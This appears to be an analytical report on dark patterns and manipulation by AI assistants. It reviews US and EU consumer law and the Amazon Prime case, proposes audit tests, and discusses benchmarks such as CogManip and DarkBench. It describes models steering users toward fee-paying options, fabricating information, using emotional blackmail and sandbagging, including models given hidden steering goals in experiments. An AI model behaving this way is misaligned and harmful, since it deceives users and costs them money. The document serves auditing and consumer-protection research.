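| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The figures come from Strahilevitz's (2022) presentation to California's privacy agency. The gap between the last two columns implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version. The aggressive version also angered people but the mild one did not, so a regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss milder designs. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version.

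When the offer used dark patterns, raising the plan's price barely changed how many people accepted it. This suggests that many who accepted were not weighing the plan's value, although nobody had to pay.

In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act immediately did not work. An assistant can use all of these methods in a chat, but the experiment used fixed screens, so it can't show how well they would work in a chat.

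### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Leaving out an important fact can make a practice deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone, but the FTC must then prove that it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Small losses to many people can count as a substantial injury. If 100,000 savers each lost $60 by taking C instead of A, the total would be $6 million. The operator could argue that savers can avoid the loss by looking up interest rates. That argument is reasonable if the assistant listed all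 three accounts with C first, but weaker if it left out A and said it had searched the market.

The FTC's 2022 staff report on dark patterns, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, groups them into designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Releases Report on Dark Patterns* (2022), the first group includes fake countdown timers and comparison sites that take payment for their rankings, as LendEDU allegedly did. The report created no new legal duties, so the FTC still has to prove deception, unfairness or a breach of a more specific statute.

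One such statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), covers online subscriptions and other deals that keep charging people until they object. Sellers must clearly disclose the main terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC relied on both statutes when it sued Amazon in 2023 over its Prime subscription. The agency alleged that Amazon had enrolled about 35 million people without their informed consent, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

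The alleged tricks included burying details about price and automatic renewal during enrolment, and labelling one button for declining Prime "No, I don't want Free Shipping" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Shoppers could qualify for free shipping without Prime, so the button misdescribed what they were refusing. The FTC also objected to the cancellation process, which Amazon called "Iliad" after Homer's long poem. By the FTC's count, cancelling took at least six clicks over four pages, while joining took one or two.

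Much of the evidence came from Amazon's own documents, which often described the sign-ups as "accidental". The FTC alleged that executives knew about the problem and that employees had asked them to fix it. This helped the FTC seek a civil penalty, which depends partly on what a company knew, although the underlying breach does not require intent to deceive.

Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the judge also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to apply. A jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the FTC announced a settlement three days later.

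Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. It also had to give people clear information about joining and cancelling, get their express consent, and offer a clear way to decline. Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the button or the cancellation process was illegal.

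The FTC could examine Amazon's screens one by one because customers who took the same route saw much the same thing. It also had a clear standard for consent, which was whether customers knew they were joining Prime. But someone who opens an account after a slanted conversation with an AI assistant knows they are opening it, so their complaint would be about why they chose it.

### Symmetrical choices in California

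California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

The accompanying regulations make this vague definition more practical by requiring symmetry. The more private choice must not take longer or be harder to make than the less private one. Offering "Accept all" beside "More information" fails this test, because a person can accept in one step but needs at least two to refuse. In 2025, California's privacy agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly because turning advertising cookies off on its site took two steps while turning them on took one.

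A business's intent is relevant under these regulations but not decisive. A business that learns its interface is a dark pattern and does not fix it may still be responsible. Deliberate ignorance also counts against a business, which could apply to an operator that lets software test layouts and never reviews the one it selects.

The law covers only choices about personal information, and it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of at least 100,000 Californians. If the savings assistant asks permission to share a user's income with C's bank, it must make refusing as easy as agreeing, but it doesn't have to make A as easy to choose as C.

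### Platforms and traders in Europe

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) looks much broader. It prohibits online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA's preamble describes dark patterns as working "either on purpose or in effect", so the Commission does not have to prove intent.

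Article 25 has two large gaps, though. It covers only online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that store information for users and make it public, and it exempts the smallest firms. It also excludes practices covered by EU unfair-practices law or data protection law. Unfair-practices law covers most attempts to sell something to a consumer, so Article 25 is of little use in a case about account C.

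The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers any business that deals with consumers. It bans misleading statements and omissions, aggressive practices, and other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. A regulator must show that the practice was likely to affect a decision but doesn't have to show that consumers lost money.

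Under the directive, a shop or comparison tool that lets people search products from different sellers must explain the main factors that determine the order of results and how important each one is. It is always illegal to hide that a seller paid for a higher place in search results, and a higher commission in return for a better place can count as payment. The definition of ranking doesn't depend on the technology, so it can cover products that an assistant names one after another in a paragraph. It is less certain that an assistant's reply always counts as a "search result".

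A separate European directive on consumer rights also bars sellers from using a default to add an extra charge to a purchase, and a customer who failed to untick preselected travel insurance can get the money back. This rule wouldn't cover the ready-made application for C, because C is the main product and adds no extra charge. A newer provision of the same directive, in force since June 2026, bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces when businesses sell financial services at a distance. That provision fits C better, but national governments have some choice about which designs their rules address.

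### The AI Act's harm threshold

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the only one of these rules written specifically for AI. It has applied since February 2025, and it bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" when three further conditions are met:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
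- It causes someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but under the article an effect is enough without an objective, and according to its preamble the harm need not be intended. It remains unclear how this applies to a system that learned a manipulative technique in training without anyone asking for it.

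The harm condition would exclude most biased shopping advice, because a loss of $60 is unlikely to be significant for one person. The article also mentions groups, so a regulator could argue that many small losses do significant harm to a group, but that reading is uncertain. The case would be much stronger against an assistant that talked someone in financial trouble into a series of payday loans.

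### How the rules differ

| Rule | Intent or effect | Does the influence have to be hidden? | Harm | Who is covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US deception law | Likely effect | Consumers must be likely to be misled | No loss needed, but the point must matter to the choice | Most businesses, though the FTC can't pursue banks |
| US unfairness law | Actual or likely effect | No | Substantial, hard to avoid and not outweighed by benefits | The same |
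| California privacy law | Effect, with intent as a factor | No | None needed | Larger businesses, for privacy choices |
| DSA, Article 25 | Effect is enough | No | None needed | Online platforms, with wide exclusions |
| EU unfair-practices law | Likely effect | No | No loss needed, but a decision must be affected | Any business dealing with consumers |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique, with an objective or effect | No | Significant, actual or likely | Suppliers and professional users of AI in the EU |

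The rules mostly avoid the disputes about motive and secrecy that divide philosophical accounts of manipulation. All of them except US deception law can cover pressure the user notices, such as a tiring cancellation process. In the savings example, EU unfair-practices law looks the most useful of the six because it covers omissions and doesn't require a large loss. The AI Act carries heavier penalties but requires much more proof.

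### What counts as an interface in a chat

An investigator can screenshot a button, but an assistant writes new text for each user, so an operator could argue that nobody designed the sentence that put someone off account A. That argument makes little difference under the FTC Act or EU unfair-practices law, which cover a seller's words and conduct in general, including what a salesperson says in a shop. It matters more under the DSA and California's privacy law, which specifically concern interfaces.

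The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, so a chat window qualifies. Article 25 covers how a company designs, organises and operates its interface. The operator of an assistant writes its standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides which version to keep after testing. The operator therefore has a lot of control over the assistant's replies without writing them.

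This reasoning is convincing if C gets three lines and A gets one in almost every conversation. It is less convincing if the model calls A "clumsy" once in 10,000 conversations and nobody can find a cause. It would be odd to call that one remark a design, though it could still mislead the person who reads it.

### Proving a pattern when every conversation differs

A single transcript often proves very little. In the headphones example, the transcript was the same whether or not the user got the best pair. An investigator therefore needs many conversations and something to compare them with.

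Suppose a regulator gets access to the savings assistant and runs 400 typical requests twice, once with the $50 fee mentioned in its instructions and once without. C comes first in 48% of the answers with the fee and 30% without it. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.4 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is strong evidence that the fee changed the ranking. If mentioning the fee never moved C out of first place, it accounts for 18 of every 48 answers that put C first, or three in eight.

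The test can't identify which real customers would otherwise have seen A first. This matters less under US deception law and EU unfair-practices law, where the standard is the likely effect on a reasonable or average consumer. It would matter more under the AI Act, where the regulator has to connect the technique to a changed decision and then to significant harm.

A rerun also depends on the operator's records, because the model, its instructions and the accounts on offer may all have changed since the complaint, and the user's stored history may have affected the original answer. If the operator keeps none of this information, a pattern is hard to prove, and the operator will also find it hard to defend itself.

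The operator's internal documents may be easier to use as evidence than the assistant's conversations. In the Amazon case, investigators found staff discussing accidental sign-ups. In a case about an assistant, the equivalent might be an instruction to play down A, or a test report showing that customers took C more often when the assistant didn't mention interest rates.

### Repeated suggestions and harder refusals

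An assistant may suggest C again the day after a user turns it down. The DSA allows the Commission to issue guidance on practices including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, giving some choices more prominence, and making a service harder to leave than to join. EU unfair-practices law bans persistent and unwanted sales messages by phone, email or "other remote media".

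An assistant that raises C in five conversations after the user has declined it could well break that ban. Mentioning C again when the user asks for a new list of accounts is different, because the user wants the information. The hard cases are in between, such as adding one line about C to answers about household budgets.

Some critics of these laws argue that people who care enough can protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested this claim in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, using the privacy settings of a video-streaming site. Obstacles, preselected options and confusing designs still worked on people whose task was to protect their privacy as much as possible. Nagging alone also worked. The result doesn't transfer directly to shopping, but it weakens the idea that a user with a clear goal is safe.

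Making refusal harder is one of the more effective dark patterns. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices they saw on real websites. Hiding options other than accepting behind an extra click raised acceptance more than any other design they tested, while visual changes to the notice had smaller effects.

In a chat, refusing can take extra messages instead of extra clicks. The user can open C by replying "yes". If they reply "no", the assistant asks why, praises C's app, and then offers to save the form for later. Accepting takes one message, while refusing takes perhaps three. An investigator can count messages as easily as clicks, but asking once why the user refused might be a real attempt to find something better.

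California's symmetry rule would apply if the choice concerned the user's data. The US requirement that subscriptions have a simple way to stop charges could apply to an assistant that handles cancellations. If a company's assistant wrote letters like those in Yang's experiment, which suspended an arrangement instead of cancelling it, the company would have trouble showing that it offered a simple way to cancel. In 2024, the FTC adopted a general rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in 2025.

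### ChatGPT's status as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can respond to users' queries. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

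OpenAI's duties under ChatGPT's DSA designation include assessing and reducing risks, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

The designation does not bring ChatGPT under Article 25, because that article covers platforms and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Reddit and Roblox, designated as platforms the same day, must follow it. OpenAI must still assess risks to consumer protection, and the DSA lists interface changes among the remedies. The audits and data access might reveal a bias in ChatGPT's product advice that no user could see. But this duty to manage risks is not a ban on manipulation, and it applies to only a few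 very large services.

Enforcement against AI assistants in 2026 has not settled when an assistant's choice of words or products becomes a dark pattern. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, for failing to warn users properly that its answers could be false, and closed the case in January after the company promised clearer warnings. In the United States, Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's shopping agent off its site, but a federal appeals court lifted an order against the agent in August. The court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

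### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would fill some of these gaps. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and keep most of that directive's content. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after the final version enters into force.

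Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. An assistant's operator could no longer avoid such a ban by showing that the assistant is not a platform. For some infringements that span several countries, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

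The proposal also lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62, including ten dark patterns. Two of these are presenting refusal as the wrong choice and making a highlighted option look like the only one. An assistant might do the first by saying, "If you don't mind wasting time on paperwork, we can skip C," and the second by telling the user that C is the account they need without mentioning that there are others.

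The Commission could add dark patterns to the list without passing a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but argue it should cover the whole list, including offline practices. They also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision the law protects. An assistant that manipulated people into long conversations could therefore break the rules even if nobody bought anything.

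Article 26 covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether the agent must check with them before every purchase, before certain purchases, or never. If the agent's provider gets paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer had chosen.

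Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy any suitable headphones for less than €160. If one shop pays the agent's provider a 5% commission, the agent would have to stop and ask before buying there. Legal 500 describes this as reserving full autonomy for agents without conflicts. This gives providers a commercial reason to refuse commissions, which may matter more than the disclosure. A user who sees a finished order with a note about commission may well confirm it, as many people accept other defaults.

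Article 26 does not cover financial services, so it would not help the saver with $10,000. Article 10 could still apply to how the assistant presents C, but the new rule on conflicts would not require the agent to stop and disclose the $50 fee.

### Would these rules catch ordinary persuasion?

Almost any effective sales pitch changes what people choose, and a good assistant may argue strongly for the account it thinks best. Companies can't easily tell from words such as "manipulate" and "autonomy" where the limit lies, and a cautious one might make its assistant too bland to be useful. APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the German e-commerce association bevh, which argues that undefined terms in the Digital Fairness Act create legal uncertainty. The association's main example is a rule about advertising to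 vulnerable people.

Existing laws limit what they prohibit. The DSA and the AI Act both state in their preambles that legitimate, lawful commercial practices, such as ordinary advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. EU unfair-practices law requires a material effect on an average consumer's decisions, and US deception law covers only what is misleading. "A pays the most, so I'd choose A" would pass all of these tests if it is true and suits the user, however many people it persuades.

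Amazon argued in court that the statute was too vague, and lost. But that statute makes fairly concrete demands, such as a simple way to cancel, so the ruling doesn't show that a general ban on manipulative interfaces would be clear enough. The first companies to face such a ban would help work out what it means.

More specific rules would reduce this problem, and several already exist. A company can check whether refusal takes more steps than acceptance, whether it has disclosed payment for a ranking, and whether it has added a charge by default. These checks cover a fair number of the dark patterns in the experiments without prohibiting honest enthusiasm. They would miss an assistant that asks only about C's strong points and describes A accurately in one dull line. A regulator would still have to rely on the vaguer wording in that case.

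## Tests for illegitimate influence by AI assistants

A regulator that relies on words such as "manipulate" still needs a way to decide whether a particular assistant has done it. It helps to separate whether a reply is a recommendation, which affects what the operator owes the user, from whether its influence is legitimate. "A pays the most, so I'd put the money there" is plainly a recommendation, and is acceptable if it is true and suits the saver. A table of accounts with no comment may recommend nothing, but its influence is illegitimate if the operator has secretly sorted it by fee.

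Influence counts as legitimate here if it works by showing people how the options serve their own aims, and if they would have no good reason to object once they learned how it worked. This standard borrows from Klenk and from Susser and colleagues, and an operator could dispute the choice.

The six tests below are a proposal drawn from existing rules and experiments, and no regulator applies them as a set. Each test is applied to the same savings assistant, which asks, "Would you like something you can set up in five minutes?" and then calls account C the best fit. It describes C's app in three lines, mentions accounts A and B without giving their interest rates, and offers to send a completed application for C. All the test results for this assistant are invented.

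### The suggestion test

One test is whether a reasonable user would take the assistant's reply as a suggestion to do a particular thing. This is the "call to action" standard from US brokerage rules. An auditor can show the reply to 100 people like the assistant's users, ask what it told them to do, if anything, and count how many name the same action. The legal standard depends on how a reasonable customer would understand the reply, not on a majority vote, but if 88 people say it told them to open C, an operator would struggle to argue that all 88 were unreasonable.

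The test can count an answer as advice. Someone who asks which account pays the most and is told "A" may report that the assistant suggested opening A. It would be more serious to treat a low score as proof that the assistant isn't steering users, because the table secretly sorted by fee might score only 10 out of 100.

### The payment test

One test is whether the ranking changes when only the payment changes. The 1984 rule for airline reservation systems rested on the same idea. An auditor sends the assistant 100 typical requests while C's bank pays the $50 fee, then sends the same requests with no fee. C comes first in 62 runs with the fee and 12 without it.

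The measure is the difference between the two rates, 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. Its standard error, which shows how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.06

This gives a plausible range of about 0.39 to 0.61, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. A hundred runs of each kind would be too few to detect a smaller bias reliably. To detect a rise from 30% to 35%, the auditor would need about 1,400 of each. An operator with a million users might still find a bias that small worthwhile, since it would put C first for 50,000 more of them.

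Everything except the fee has to stay the same, including the deal the customer gets. If C's bank spent the money on a bonus for new savers, C would be a better account and ought to move up. Moving the fee to B in a third set of runs also helps. If B then moves to the top, the fee is driving the ranking, but if C stays there, something about C itself may be responsible.

The test fails when payment has already influenced the model's training. Suppose the operator rewarded the model during training whenever a user opened C, then removed every mention of the fee from its instructions. C might come first in 62 runs with the fee and 62 without it, a difference of zero, even though the fee caused the ranking.

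### The shuffle test

One test is to give the assistant the same options in different orders and see whether its pick changes. Expedia used this method with hotels, and ACES used it in its shop. Three accounts can be arranged in six orders, so running each order 20 times puts every account in each position 40 times. Suppose the assistant ranks account C first in 26 of the 40 runs where it reads C first, 24 of the 40 where it reads C second, and 24 of the 40 where it reads C third.

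The largest gap is 5 percentage points. With so few runs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11 points between two places. The assistant therefore passes, but it could still have a modest position effect. The auditor should also repeat each order several times, because a language model can give different answers to identical input.

A pass shows only that the answer is stable. An assistant instructed to favour C will pass, because it favours C wherever C appears. A harmless assistant can also fail. For a saver who cares about both interest and access, A and B may be almost equally good, and an assistant that picks whichever it read first has done little wrong, unless a comparison site is selling the first place.

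### The coverage test

One test is whether the assistant's questions and comparisons covered the features on which rivals are better. Li's experiment on selective questions suggests this test, because the AI reviewer found the slant when it checked the question but not when it checked the recommendation.

Before reading the conversation, the auditor lists the features on which at least one rival beats the promoted option by enough to matter to some users. For C, these are the interest rate, where A and B are both better, and easy access, where B is better. The score is the number of listed features that the assistant asked about or compared. This assistant covered only set-up time and the app, so it scores 0 out of 2.

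The list should include rivals that the assistant left out. Otherwise, an assistant could improve its score by dropping A and comparing only B and C. But the auditor has to decide how far to look for these rivals. A fair limit is the market that users reasonably believe the assistant covers, which for a bank's own assistant may be that bank's accounts.

An assistant could pass by mentioning the rate but still steer people away from A, as in "A pays 4.2%, if you can face the paperwork." An honest assistant could fail by answering only "C" to a saver who said, "I've compared the rates and I need an account open today." The auditor should therefore exclude features the user has already dealt with. A longer list isn't always better for the user, since an answer that compares 20 features can make the two that matter hard to find.

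### The refusal test

An auditor can test whether refusing an option is as easy as accepting it. California's privacy rules apply this test to choices about personal data, and it can be applied to savings accounts by counting messages. In the earlier example, accepting C takes one message and refusing it takes three. The auditor should also check how much work it takes to open a rival account. If the assistant fills in a form for C but sends anyone who wants A to the bank's website, the two choices are unequal even if saying "no" to C ends the conversation immediately.

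Extra steps sometimes protect people. If a saver turned down an account after the assistant wrongly said it had a monthly charge, one further message correcting the mistake would be useful, but a simple count of steps would mark it as an obstacle. The test would also pass two equally prominent buttons beneath a false claim that account C pays 4.5%.

Counting offers within a single conversation misses those repeated across conversations. An assistant that accepts "no" at once but raises C again every morning should fail, so the auditor needs to follow some test accounts for several weeks.

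### The hindsight test

One test is whether users would keep their choice after learning how the assistant presented it. This matters under the hidden-influence account of manipulation. The debriefing in the sponsored-book experiment, after which some readers gave up their books, shows how to run the test.

The auditor randomly splits people who have chosen C but not yet moved their money into two groups. One group confirms or changes the choice. The other does the same after learning that the fee affected the ranking and that the answer left out the rivals' interest rates. If 8 of 100 people switch in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second, the estimated effect of learning about the presentation is a 22 percentage point increase in switching, with a standard error of about 5 points.

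Without the first group, the auditor would blame the presentation for ordinary changes of mind. Even with that group, people may keep C because switching is a nuisance or because they can't work out which account is better. In the experiment with two index funds, telling people about the bank's interest made no detectable difference, so a test of this kind might well have passed advice that left them with the worse fund.

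Annoyance can push the result the other way. On hearing about the fee, a saver who hates paperwork might give up C and the $360 it would have paid, choose A out of irritation and never finish the application.

### From six results to a verdict

Adding up the passes and failures would be misleading, because some failures matter much more than others. The suggestion test should not count towards illegitimacy at all. It shows whether the assistant gave advice, and therefore how good a reason the operator needs for the option that comes first.

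Clearly failing the payment test should be enough to judge an assistant's influence illegitimate, unless users knew about the payment and understood what it changed. The operator can try to prove that they did by running the hindsight test on people who have seen its notice. If those people understood the notice, few of them should switch after a fuller explanation.

Failing the coverage, refusal or shuffle test should count as illegitimate influence when the slant favours an option that benefits the operator, or when the operator knows about the slant and leaves it in place. Otherwise the failure is a defect to repair. The hindsight test shows how much users mind, but passing it can't excuse a ranking that someone paid for.

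The table compares the assistant that pushes C with two others. One returns a full table of rates, access and set-up times but secretly sorts it by a score that includes the fee. The other writes, "A pays the most, B is easier to withdraw from and C is quicker to open. If you won't need the money this year, I'd take A."

| Test | Assistant that pushes C | Silent table sorted by fee | Open advice to take A |
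| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion: people who heard one | 88 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Payment: change in C's first-place rate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shuffle: largest gap between input positions | 5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage: rivals' better features included | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Refusal: messages to accept and to refuse | 1 and 3 | No offer made | 1 and 1 |
| Hindsight: extra switching | 22 points | 15 points | 1 point |
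| Verdict | Recommendation, illegitimate | No recommendation, illegitimate | Recommendation, legitimate |

The verdict on the first assistant rests mainly on the payment test. If the fee never moved C out of first place, it accounts for 50 of C's 62 first places. If those 50 savers all took C when they would otherwise have taken A, they would lose $3,000 a year in total, and the operator would collect $2,500. The coverage and refusal results help explain how the assistant turns first place into sales, so the operator would have to change the opening question and stop arguing with people who say no, as well as remove the fee from the ranking formula.

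Running several tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of the last five had a 5% chance of wrongly failing an assistant, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful failure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An auditor should therefore set the pass marks in advance and repeat any failed test on fresh conversations before accusing anyone.

### What developers' own rules cover

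AI companies also publish rules about how their models may influence people. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current edition dates from 29 October 2026 and is built around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that pushes C works against this value, and one that preselects A without explanation might too, even though A pays more.

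*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage close to the hindsight test. The passage tells the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences", or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

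A model can apply this rule in every conversation, not just in the sample an auditor can test. But it has to predict the user's reaction rather than record it as the hindsight test does, and a model that has learned to favour C may also predict that savers will be happy with C.

In an earlier edition, published in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) prohibited its models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other providers of language models. In one example, a user on the free plan had little money and mostly wanted coding hints and polished emails. The approved reply offered to compare the plans and said that the free one might still be enough, while the rejected reply told the user to upgrade.

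This rule has the same aim as the payment test, since OpenAI's income should not affect the advice. It is narrower, however, because it protects users only from the companies that make the models. C's fee goes to the operator, which may have built its assistant on another company's model.

The same edition also let operators promote their own goods. In another example, a store called Acme told its assistant not to mention other shops and to steer customers towards Acme's products, without disparaging competitors. OpenAI said the assistant should follow this instruction. That seems reasonable, because people who talk to Acme's assistant know whose it is, and the coverage test would compare only Acme's products. An assistant that offered to search every bank would mislead people if it followed the same instruction.

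Mowshowitz considers the 2026 edition similar in philosophy and practice to what came before, but complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example about the free plan has the same weakness. It would be harder and more useful to say what an assistant should tell someone who would save half an hour but lose $60 with C.

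Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution for its Claude models. Outsiders can check whether a model follows a definite rule more easily than whether it has good character. Good character might work better where no rule applies, such as in deciding whether one dull line about A is fair, but outsiders can judge it only by what the model does. The six tests would apply equally to both companies' models because they measure replies.

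Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI tested its models against earlier editions of the Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those tests cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so a model could score 87% and still give biased advice whenever a fee was involved.

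### Manipulation scores in DarkBench and CogManip

Researchers have built benchmarks, or fixed sets of test situations, to measure manipulative behaviour by models. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, DarkBench, identified dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. DarkBench looks for behaviours such as flattery, brand bias, claims to have human feelings or memories, harmful advice, and "sneaking", which means adding or changing content without saying so. Because the figure combines these behaviours, it doesn't show how often shopping advice is biased. It also measures what the models wrote, not what users did as a result.

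Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both in *CogManip*. They tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, 200 of which were requests for consumer advice. Each conversation lasted four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. An AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 each averaged more than 30 points. The other nine models scored significantly lower, including GPT-5.4, which is about as capable as the highest scorers, so a capable model doesn't have to be manipulative. Consumer advice was one of the three riskiest categories, with an average score above 26.5 and more than five strategies per conversation.

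The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 (gave in completely) to 1 (fully independent). Across 65 averages, one for each model in each category, resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with the manipulation score. This is weaker evidence that manipulation works than the correlation suggests, because the user was a language model and the same judge gave both scores. The judge may have rated resistance lower when it found a lot of manipulation.

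The most common strategies were not the most damaging. Each extra point for faking authority was associated with a drop of about 0.13 in resistance, compared with 0.03 for flattering feedback, which was far more common. Higher scores for "strategic sandbagging", one of the three most common strategies, were associated with slightly more resistance. A total score can therefore rise because of behaviour that does users little harm.

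The consumer scenarios also had no obviously best option, so Yue and colleagues could show that a model used fabrication or false urgency, but not that a user lost $60 by following its advice. CogManip can usefully supplement the coverage test, which misses loaded wording, but it can't replace the payment or hindsight tests.

In a further 4,000 conversations, Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 either a hidden goal, such as steering the user towards one option, or an instruction to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. With the hidden goals, DeepSeek's score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. With the benign instruction, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Users' resistance to GPT-5.4 barely changed in either case.

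An operator's instruction can thus have a large effect on one model and almost none on another, so an auditor should repeat the payment test whenever the operator changes models. Yue and colleagues call for audits of system prompts, which would expose an instruction to push C. But finding no such instruction is not enough to rule out problems, since DeepSeek fabricated information more often in the original runs than with either added instruction.

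### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a separate program could protect people during a conversation. Their AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat. A language model reads each exchange, and if it detects a dark pattern, the dog barks, names the suspected type and shows a short prompt to reflect.

In the experiment, 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was instructed to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies. Some participants had no protection. Others read a briefing beforehand, and some of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The rest saw the dog's warnings during the chat. Half of them could dismiss the warnings, and the other half had to write a reply before continuing.

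| Protection | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, though the briefings may also have helped a little. The warning that required a reply may have been less effective because it was tiresome, but with 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be due to chance.

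One choice closely resembled the savings example. The chatbot praised a Paris hotel as "a boutique gem" and described a rival in one plain sentence, although the promoted hotel cost more and had lower ratings. All participants could check the prices and ratings through a link. Half of the unprotected participants chose the promoted hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw warnings they could dismiss.

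The dog's warnings were often wrong. Measured against the researchers' script, it gave each person in the dismissible-warning group about nine correct warnings and four false ones. Constant barking might have made people reject suggestions in general, including good ones, and rejecting the suggestion counted as success for eight of the ten dark patterns. The hotel result matters because general suspicion is a less convincing explanation for choosing the cheaper and better-rated hotel.

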